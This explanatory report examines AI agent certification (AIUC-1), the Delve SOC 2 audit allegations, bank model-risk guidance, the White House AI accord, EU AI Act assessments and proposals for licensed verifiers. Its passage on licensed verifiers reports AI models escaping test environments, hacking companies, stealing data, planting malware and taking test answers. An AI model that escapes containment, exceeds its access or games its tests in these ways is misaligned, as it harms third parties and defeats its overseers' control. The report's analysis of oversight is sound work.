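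According to Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on each policy and may earn more when the insurer has fewer losses. That extra commission might be a weak deterrent. Suppose AIUC would receive $100,000 in extra commission after a good year. A $5 million claim could eliminate that payment, but AIUC wouldn't owe the insurer anything. A 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $2,000, far below the $50,000 fee.

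AIUC also has its reputation to protect. If it bore a tenth of the claim, it would still come out $40,000 ahead by certifying the weak agent. But if the agent's failure also cost it $2 million in future business, equal to the fees from 40 certificates, its expected loss would rise by $40,000, cancelling that gain. A loss of that size is plausible for a young company whose only important product is trust. However, a certifier that sold no insurance would have the same incentive to protect its reputation.

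The insurer that pays the claims has the strongest reason to check AIUC's work. It could demand the test results, commission its own tests or stop working with AIUC after heavy losses. But its financial interest stops at the policy's limit. If a policy paid at most $1 million, the remaining $4 million of a $5 million loss would fall on the agent's owner or the people the agent harmed.

### The comparison with credit ratings

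Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC similarly earns money from companies that want a good result. It also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser and Mindgard both cite security researcher Zack Korman, who believes this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

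AIUC's founders reject the comparison to rating agencies because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. This does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency that has no stake in the bonds it rates. But the strength of the reply depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears, which AIUC could make public. The reply also doesn't apply to certified companies that don't buy insurance.

The company seeking a certificate has other ways to influence the result. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit will cover. It could seek certification for an agent that answers questions and leave out another that issues refunds. AIUC proposed a definition in its July filing, but as an addition to the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

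The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged confidence in SOC reports. AIUC already controls who may audit, so it could assign auditors at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. It could also have a second auditor recheck a random sample of cases.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the law should require makers of the most advanced AI systems to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risks. Under AIUC-1, by contrast, the company picks its auditor and can decline the insurance.

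Zeltser nevertheless considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested for risks specific to agents, which an ordinary SOC 2 report doesn't cover. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers may have to ask the supplier for these details, because AIUC-1 encourages companies to limit what they publish about their systems to avoid helping attackers.

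He also warns that companies may be able to meet some safety and society requirements with documents alone. The warning fits the two society requirements well, since a company can meet them by documenting its safeguards. It is less convincing for safety as a whole, because three of the twelve safety requirements call for outside tests every quarter.

AIUC itself warns in its filing that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If AIUC's scenarios missed a type of attack, every certified agent might be vulnerable to it, and one insurer could face many claims at once.

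### Other designs for a certificate

The assurance process by Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University relies more on people's accounts of how a system works in practice. The assessor establishes who is responsible for each stage of a system's life and interviews those people, then grades the organisation's practices and writes a report modelled on accountants' reports. At the furniture shop, interviews might reveal that staff routinely approve refunds without reading them, which an attack on the agent would not show. But interviews are a poor way to find out whether a prompt injection works.

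Kim and colleagues tried their process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and asked experts to assess the process. They reported early evidence that the process was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. Two cases can't show whether organisations that go through the process have fewer failures afterwards, and both tools have less freedom to act than an agent that handles orders and refunds.

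A certificate could also apply to only one version of an agent. It would list the model, instructions, tools and permissions that the certifier tested, and would lapse if any of them changed. A buyer could then check whether the agent in use matches the certificate. But agents such as Claude Code change so often that the certificate would rarely be valid for long.

As a compromise, AIUC's filing recommends that a bank record the configuration it has approved and list the kinds of change that require a new check, such as a different model, new instructions or a higher transaction limit. The bank would then repeat only the tests that the change could affect. If the furniture shop raised its refund limit, for example, it would retest refunds but not the agent's tone with angry customers. This works for changes whose effects are easy to isolate, but a new model could affect everything the agent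 does, so the shop would have to repeat all the tests.

### Do certified agents fail less?

There appear to be no public figures comparing failures or insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents. AIUC's filing and ElevenLabs' announcement describe requirements and tests but don't include such a comparison. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, two AIUC representatives said that historical loss data no longer work for AI. If they are right, an insurer has to set its first prices largely from test results, without knowing how well those results predict claims.

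Good evidence will take time because large claims are probably rare. If 4 percent of uncertified agents and 2 percent of certified ones led to a claim each year, a researcher would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the same formula that was applied to Claude Code's pass rates.

Even then, the certificate might not be the cause. Companies that volunteer for certification may already be more careful, or may submit their safest agents. A better comparison would follow similar agents whose makers had all applied, some already certified and others still waiting. AIUC could also publish how often agents fail their quarterly tests and whether agents with worse results later produce more claims, which would at least show whether the tests measure something that matters to the insurer.

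## The Delve allegations and the worth of a compliance report

The company that supplies the furniture shop's agent may not have an AIUC-1 certificate, but it may well have a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain these reports. In March 2026 an anonymous author called DeepDelver accused Delve of faking hundreds of them, which Delve denies.

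### How a SOC 2 report is made

Accountants have issued SOC reports since 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Only a licensed accounting firm may issue one. The firm examines a company's controls, which are rules and safeguards such as cancelling employees' logins when they leave. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, the firm judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, it also judges whether they worked over a period of months.

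Suppose the shop's supplier wants a Type II report. The supplier describes its system, lists its controls and collects evidence that it follows them. The accountant then decides how to test each control. To test the rule about logins, the accountant might pick ten people who left and compare each person's last day with the day their access ended. If one of them could still log in two weeks after leaving, the accountant records an exception and considers whether it is serious enough to change the overall opinion.

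| Part of the report | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| Overall opinion | The accountant |
| Signed statement that the description is accurate | The company |
| Description of the system | The company |
| List of controls | The company |
| Tests of the controls, and their results | The accountant |
| Other information, such as reasons for an exception | The company |

Compliance software helps with the company's share of this work. It can collect settings from cloud accounts, supply template policies and show which controls still lack evidence. It also gives the accountant one place to review the material. Many vendors of this software also refer their customers to accounting firms.

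### What DeepDelver alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after leaving MIT, and investors later valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred customers to say that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. Kaushik confirmed to customers that the spreadsheet had been public and contained links to draft reports, but said the email's other claims were false.

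In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) says they work for one of those customers and investigated the leak with people from others. The group found 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. One awkward sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them.

The 259 Type II reports also had identical test results, DeepDelver alleges, down to a missing word. In each one, the accountant supposedly couldn't test certain controls because no security incident had occurred, no important staff had changed roles and no customer had left. If each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping all its customers for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be

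0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 1 in 600,000.

Some drafts allegedly contained the accountant's opinion and test results before the customer had described its company. If so, someone wrote the conclusions before any audit.

The identical text is strong evidence of a template, but drafts can't show what the accountants did afterwards. DeepDelver's evidence on that point is weaker. They compared drafts with final reports and found that only a digital signature had changed, giving two customers as examples. They also allege that the report on their own company recorded a successful check of daily backups, although the company made none and Delve's software couldn't read its backup settings.

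Other false results might have come from customers misleading the accountant. DeepDelver admits that the company accepted Delve's ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place. An accountant who read those minutes could have believed the meeting happened.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve advertised American auditors but sent more than 99 percent of recent customers to two firms run from India. The auditors' location matters if Delve misled customers about it or if nobody with an American licence supervised the audits, but it is not in itself evidence of bad work.

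### Delve's reply and later events

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that it issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve describes the ready-made minutes and policies as templates that customers must correct, and says that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same controls.

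That last point is a good answer to DeepDelver's finding that 321 of 322 public web pages about Delve customers' security listed the same controls, since two companies can sensibly adopt the same rule about logins. But test results depend on what happened at each company, and Delve's reply doesn't explain why 259 reports had the same results. Delve also says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. Both sides therefore agree that a draft came first, but they disagree about what it contained and whether any testing followed. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence than the reports, because they should record what the auditors examined and when.

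On 24 March Delve offered customers free new audits and security tests, according to TechInformed. Some customers left anyway, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among them. TechInformed also cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled certification for LiteLLM. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM's gateway that same week. LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certificates using one of Delve's rivals and independent auditors. Its decision doesn't show that the earlier audits were false, or that better ones would have stopped the attack.

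In a video on 3 April, Kaushik and Kocalar called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and blamed a malicious actor. The next day Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the investor had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. That loss of trust does not establish whether the audits were sound. Kaushik also apologised for shortcomings during Delve's rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). Kocalar said the company would continue.

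Analytics Drift reported that, as of 4 April, no regulator had begun formal action. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has since tightened its checks on firms that issue SOC 2 reports, without naming Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told reviewers in May that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures don't meet professional standards. If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the auditors who signed those reports would not meet those standards, regardless of who supplied the template.

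### Why nobody might notice a bad report

The company under audit pays for the report because its customers ask for one. DeepDelver writes that many large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the evidence, and DeepDelver's company lost several sales because it didn't have any.

A few careful customers could therefore be enough to make cheating unprofitable. DeepDelver's company spent about 4 hours, plus 2 per employee, getting its report through Delve, and more than 200 hours when it later did the work properly. A company with 20 employees would save about 156 hours by taking the quick route. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that is worth $15,600. If the company hoped to make ten sales at a profit of $20,000 each, and one of those customers investigated and decided not to buy, it would lose $20,000, more than it had saved.

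But each customer has a reason to leave the investigating to others, since it takes time and also protects the supplier's other customers. A copied report can also look normal to someone who reads only that one. The pattern DeepDelver describes became visible only when someone could compare hundreds of reports.

The profession's own inspectors had a similar problem, because a single report gives a reviewer nothing to compare. Other accountants review the accounting firms in the AICPA's programme once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The new guidance warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and suggests that reviewers who suspect trouble compare several reports, often about five. If a firm had copied 40 percent of its reports, five chosen at random would include at least two copies about two-thirds of the time.

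Finding bad audits also doesn't guarantee a quick response. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, describes BF Borgers, a firm that audited publicly traded companies. Official inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, but the firm faced few consequences for years before the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fabricating audit records. Oliver points out that it is less clear who oversees SOC 2 reports on private companies.

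### What would remain if the allegations were false

The most serious allegations, of invented evidence and test results written in advance, concern Delve and particular auditors. Corporate Compliance Insights' *SOC 2 Broken Delve Scandal Shows* argues that Delve didn't create the underlying problem but may have "industrialized it". Even if every allegation turned out to be false, under both SOC 2 and AIUC-1 companies would still choose and pay their own auditors, decide which systems the audit covers, and sell to customers who may not read the result.

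Auditors also face pressure from software companies that refer clients to them, because those companies want audits to be quick and successful. An auditor who fails one company risks losing that client, but one who gets 300 clients a year through a single software company could lose them all by annoying it. Customers may be free to choose another auditor, as Delve says its customers are, but many will accept the one suggested.

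The AICPA had noticed this before the Delve case. In February its *Journal of Accountancy* warned that accountants' independence could be questioned if they accepted unrealistic deadlines, or if the company referring clients to them promised good results. In April its ethics staff, in *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), described such arrangements as a significant threat to compliance with the AICPA's code of conduct.

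Some warnings come from firms with something to gain. Plante Moran, which sells audits, argues in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) that automated tools make an auditor's credibility more important. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. But a company struggles to keep up false accounts once it runs short of money, whereas a supplier with a worthless SOC 2 report may carry on for years if nobody attacks it.

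### How to examine a report

The furniture shop should first check the report's scope. The report may cover the supplier's older products but not the system that runs the agent, or a period that ended before the agent existed. The shop should also check that the categories in the description match the ones the accountant tested. DeepDelver alleges that one company claimed an audit of all five categories when the tests covered only security.

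The tests and their results deserve the most time. A supplier might describe a safeguard that never appears among the tested controls. DeepDelver alleges that this happened even in Lovable's report, for which a different auditor had written tests specific to the company. "No exceptions noted" also means little if it is followed by a statement that the accountant couldn't test the control. A few exceptions can be reassuring, because an accountant who found that 2 of 25 former employees had kept their logins too long must have looked at the records.

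Checking the auditor's licence takes a few minutes. State boards publish registers of accounting firms, and some, such as the Minnesota Board of Accountancy, also publish disciplinary orders. SOC 2 Auditors' *AICPA membership verification SOC 2 auditor* recommends looking up the firm's latest peer review as well. The shop should also check that the licence number in the report belongs to the firm on the cover, because DeepDelver claims to have found a draft with one firm's name and another's number. These checks can expose an impostor, but they can't show that a real accountant did the work.

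IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the software company, and how many clients it audits each year. The number of clients allows a rough estimate of the time available for each audit. If ten auditors each work 230 days a year and together issue 400 reports, they can spend an average of less than six person-days on each one.

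IANS also advises companies to pick 5 to 10 of their own security claims at random and look for the evidence. A buyer can ask a supplier to do the same while the buyer watches. The web pages DeepDelver studied listed 51 controls. The table gives the chance that a random sample would include at least one false claim.

| False claims among 51 | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
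| 5 | 42% | 68% |
| 26 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Five checks would almost certainly expose a supplier that had made up half its controls, but would probably not catch a supplier that had neglected one important safeguard. The shop should therefore choose some checks itself. It could ask for evidence of who can read its customers' addresses and when the supplier last restored its data from a backup. The evidence should be dated and identify the system. DeepDelver points out that a screenshot of laptop settings with no name on it could come from any laptop.

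A large bank can insist on all this before it signs a contract, but a supplier may offer a small shop only the report. The shop still has reason to read it, because companies that rely on a flawed report may be liable themselves, as lawyers at Jackson Lewis warn in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*. The shop can also limit what it gives the supplier, for example by letting the agent see delivery addresses but not payment details. It still has to test the agent's refunds itself, because a supplier can protect customers' data and still sell an agent that refunds the wrong person.

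## What official rules require: inside or outside checkers

For both SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Governments could require something stricter, but most official rules on AI let companies use their own staff, an outside firm or both to do the checking. US banks have long experience with this choice, because one of their regulators published guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997.

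### How US banks check their models

In banking, a model is usually a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bad model can lead a bank to lend to the wrong people or to set aside too little money for losses.

On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced their main guidance on such models, which dated from 2011. The three were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve published the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

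The regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts examine a model critically and get its problems corrected. The experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Suppose a bank built its model for predicting loan defaults on data from years when few people were out of work. A checker has to recognise why that matters, be willing to tell the lending department, and be able to stop the bank from using the model until someone fixes it.

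A checker who lacks any one of these achieves little. Let *e* be the chance that the checker finds a serious fault, *r* the chance that the checker then reports it, and *c* the chance that the bank acts on the report. The chance that the bank corrects the fault is

*e* × *r* × *c*.

In a made-up example, an outside firm finds 80 percent of a bank's faults and reports 90 percent of those, but managers act on only 40 percent of its reports, so the bank corrects 29 percent of its faults. An in-house team finds 60 percent and reports 70 percent of those, but managers act on 80 percent of its reports, so the bank corrects 34 percent. If the bank's directors made managers act on 80 percent of the outside firm's reports too, the bank would correct 58 percent.

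This helps to explain why the regulators write that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on how a bank organises its risk department. They do warn of conflicts of interest when the people who develop and validate models report to different managers with different incentives, but they don't tell banks to put validators in a separate department or to hire outsiders.

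The 2011 guidance was more specific, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice, such as tying pay to the quality of their work | Enough to stay objective |
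| Board of directors | Approve the bank's policies and review them every year | No specific duties |
| Bought models | Get evidence from the vendor, validate independently and plan for disruptions | Understand the model, monitor it and compare its output with real results |
| Banks it applies to | No minimum size at first | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The change gives banks more freedom to match the checking to the risk, but it also removes advice that may have been useful, including the suggestion about validators' pay. Some evidence supports that suggestion. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors became far more honest under a package of changes that included paying them for accuracy.

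Banks buy many of their models, and the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The regulators recommend validating these models too, and accept validation "either by internal or outside parties". A validator who can't read the code can still compare predictions with results. If a vendor's model predicts that about 100 of 5,000 borrowers will default and 150 do, something is probably wrong with the model or with how the bank uses it. The furniture shop can check its agent's refunds in a similar way without seeing the agent's instructions.

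A bank that hires an outside validator should still oversee the work. Its internal auditors may then examine whether the whole process is effective, without repeating the validation.

The guidance isn't compulsory. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### What bank examiners ask about agents

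A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a bank's formula for predicting defaults, but not an agent that emails borrowers and changes their repayment dates. The regulators refer banks to their general risk management for such an agent.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the regulators would ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. They apparently hadn't done so by 2 December, the last date covered by the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which lists no such request. It does list proposed guidance from September on managing the risks of outside suppliers, and the OCC extended the comment period for that proposal in November.

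An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that regulators were right to stop applying the old framework to language models but wrong to put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test their agents and who challenges them.

Bank examiners have begun asking about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that questions about AI had become part of routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions in September that examiners may use.

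On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework bases the amount of checking on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC suggests uses with more serious consequences may need tighter limits, closer human oversight and "more independent validation".

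Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adjust the frequency and independence of its checks to how often the system changes and how far the bank relies on a supplier's updates. The framework doesn't equate independence with hiring an outside firm, and the law firm notes that it creates no new requirements for banks. Still, a bank has good reason to prepare an answer if it expects an examiner to ask who challenges its payment agent.

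### The White House accord and its auditors

Some AI model makers have promised to use both inside and outside checkers. On 29 September 2026 the White House unveiled an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

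The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

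A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments Stan lists also don't set qualifications for auditors, specify a standard for the audit or include a promise to publish the results. Auditors may start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, clean reports from two companies could mean quite different things.

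Even the auditor's job is unclear. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If that means watching the models every day, the auditor would be sharing the internal team's work, and someone else would have to judge how well they did it. The auditor could instead examine the internal team's work, a role more like that of a bank's internal auditors but with greater independence.

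The companies also promised controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This matters to the furniture shop because its agent can access customers' records. But the shop would get answers to only some of its questions from an audit of the AI laboratory.

| What the shop wants to know | What an audit of the laboratory could tell it |
|---|---|
| Does the model try to get into systems it shouldn't? | Potentially a lot, if the audit tests the promised controls |
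| Would the laboratory notice if the model started behaving differently? | Something, if the audit covers the laboratory's monitoring |
| Has the software company changed the agent's instructions? | Nothing, because the change happens outside the laboratory |
| Does the agent refund the right customers? | Nothing, because this depends on the shop's rules and records |

The shop would learn even this much only if the laboratory shared the report and the audit covered the model the agent uses. If the agent ran on a model from a company outside the accord, such as Mistral, the audits wouldn't help.

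### Self-assessment and outside assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets out when a supplier may check its own system. The strictest of these rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI that is part of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security.

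Article 43 lets the supplier do the whole assessment itself for most uses on the Act's list. Outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products that already need outside approval.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates.

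| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully follow EU-recognised standards | The supplier or an outside body, as the supplier prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually an outside body, as part of that approval | 2 August 2028 |

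The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products.

The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the risks of other AI systems were different. This argument concerns who is competent to check the systems and does not imply that suppliers judge themselves fairly.

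National authorities approve the outside bodies, called notified bodies, and can withdraw that approval. Unlike AIUC, a notified body may not advise the supplier on the system it assesses. But the supplier still usually chooses and pays the notified body, so this arrangement doesn't remove the financial pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

The furniture shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. An agent that ranked applicants for warehouse jobs would, and the company that sold it could assess it without an outside checker. As the deployer, the shop would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

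If the shop instead used its customer service agent to rank applicants, it could become the provider under the law. It would then have to do the conformity assessment itself, even though it may not understand how the system works.

A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, the supplier can avoid this by planning and documenting the changes in the original assessment. These rules may be difficult to apply to an agent that changes as often as Claude Code did in April 2026, because someone would have to decide which of its many updates were substantial.

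### The case for licensed verifiers

Some critics want outside checks that don't depend on an AI company's goodwill. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) base their argument on incidents that AI companies disclosed in summer 2026. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, and Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

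In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake. Anthropic's models had then broken into three other companies. The models had stolen data from one and planted malware at another. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time.

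Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress that would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". These would judge whether an AI company's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield expect the law to create a profession outside the AI laboratories and to give insurers evidence they could trust.

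The incidents show that AI companies can miss their own serious failures, but an outside verifier might have missed them too. A verifier that read Anthropic's safety plan once a year could have approved it while the contractor's test environment was still connected to the internet. It would have had a better chance of catching the problem if it could read the logs or try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. A legal duty to report incidents would deal more directly with companies that keep quiet, though it wouldn't help with break-ins the company hadn't noticed.

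Freedman and Hadfield compare AI companies with Boeing, which doesn't decide alone whether its planes are safe, and with public companies, which can't audit their own accounts. In practice, aviation and auditing both mix inside and outside checks. The US aviation regulator lets some of Boeing's own employees do certification work on its behalf, and public companies pay their auditors. Freedman and Hadfield don't explain who would choose and pay the new verifiers. Licensing verifiers would still improve on purely private schemes if the government could revoke the licences of verifiers that were too lenient.

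The proposal would do little directly for the furniture shop, because wrong refunds are not catastrophic risks. It could help indirectly if people trained to verify AI laboratories later tested ordinary agents.

### What third-party assessment can do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's results, testing the system with different methods, and adding expertise the developer lacks. It insists that they complement internal safety work and can't replace it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, since it lets them decide when to invite outsiders and what to ask them. But its account of the practical problems is detailed and mostly persuasive.

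To confirm a result, an assessor can repeat the developer's tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or check whether the results justify the conclusion. Repeating a test may reveal that a small change in wording alters the answer. An assessor reviewing the method might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles. Checking the reasoning can reveal that a developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Documents show how a safeguard should work, but the real one may behave differently.

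Assessors who choose their own methods can find problems that the developer never thought to look for. They might attack the safeguards as a criminal would, or study how a model handles ambiguous instructions over a long task. The Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can do some of this open-ended work if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Bank regulators similarly hold that a good challenger can come from inside the bank.

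Outside experts can also help the developer design its tests. A biologist might know which laboratory steps an amateur trying to make a weapon would fail at, and so which questions to ask the model. This help improves the tests but makes the biologist a poor choice to judge them later.

The furniture shop could use outsiders in all three ways. One firm could rerun the software company's refund tests, another could invent its own scams, and a fraud specialist could help the shop's staff write better tests.

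### Access, expertise and cost

Outside assessors can check only what a developer lets them see. To repeat a test properly, they need almost the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. To study what a model can do without its safeguards, they may need a version with fewer of them. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", to protect trade secrets and the model itself. This is reasonable, as the theft of credentials through Trivy showed how dangerous a compromised checker can be. But if the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can also limit what assessors find. A law licensing verifiers could give them a right of access and set security rules for them to follow.

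Freedman and Hadfield disagree with the Forum about whether there are enough experts. They write that the missing piece "isn't technical talent", and say that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have much of the necessary skill. The Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. Both could be right, since a few experts may be enough for the leading AI labs but not for the thousands of companies that deploy agents. METR and Apollo already work inside OpenAI under its assessment pilot, and the six companies in the accord are all looking for auditors at the same time.

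How much work a check takes depends partly on how close the result is to the limit. Suppose a laboratory promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete 20 percent of a certain kind of hacking task, and reports that its new model completed 18 of 100. The formula used earlier for Claude Code's daily tests gives a margin of 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 20 percent. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,400 tasks. If a person needed ten minutes to check each result, the checking alone would take about six weeks of full-time work. A model that completed only 2 of 100 tasks would need much less testing.

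A compulsory assessment also takes a larger share of a small supplier's revenue. If it cost $500,000, a company with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with $5 million would pay 10 percent. The start-up might then sell its agent only for uses that don't need the assessment, or sell itself to a larger company. The EU's AI Act tries to limit this burden by requiring lower assessment fees for smaller suppliers, in proportion to their size.
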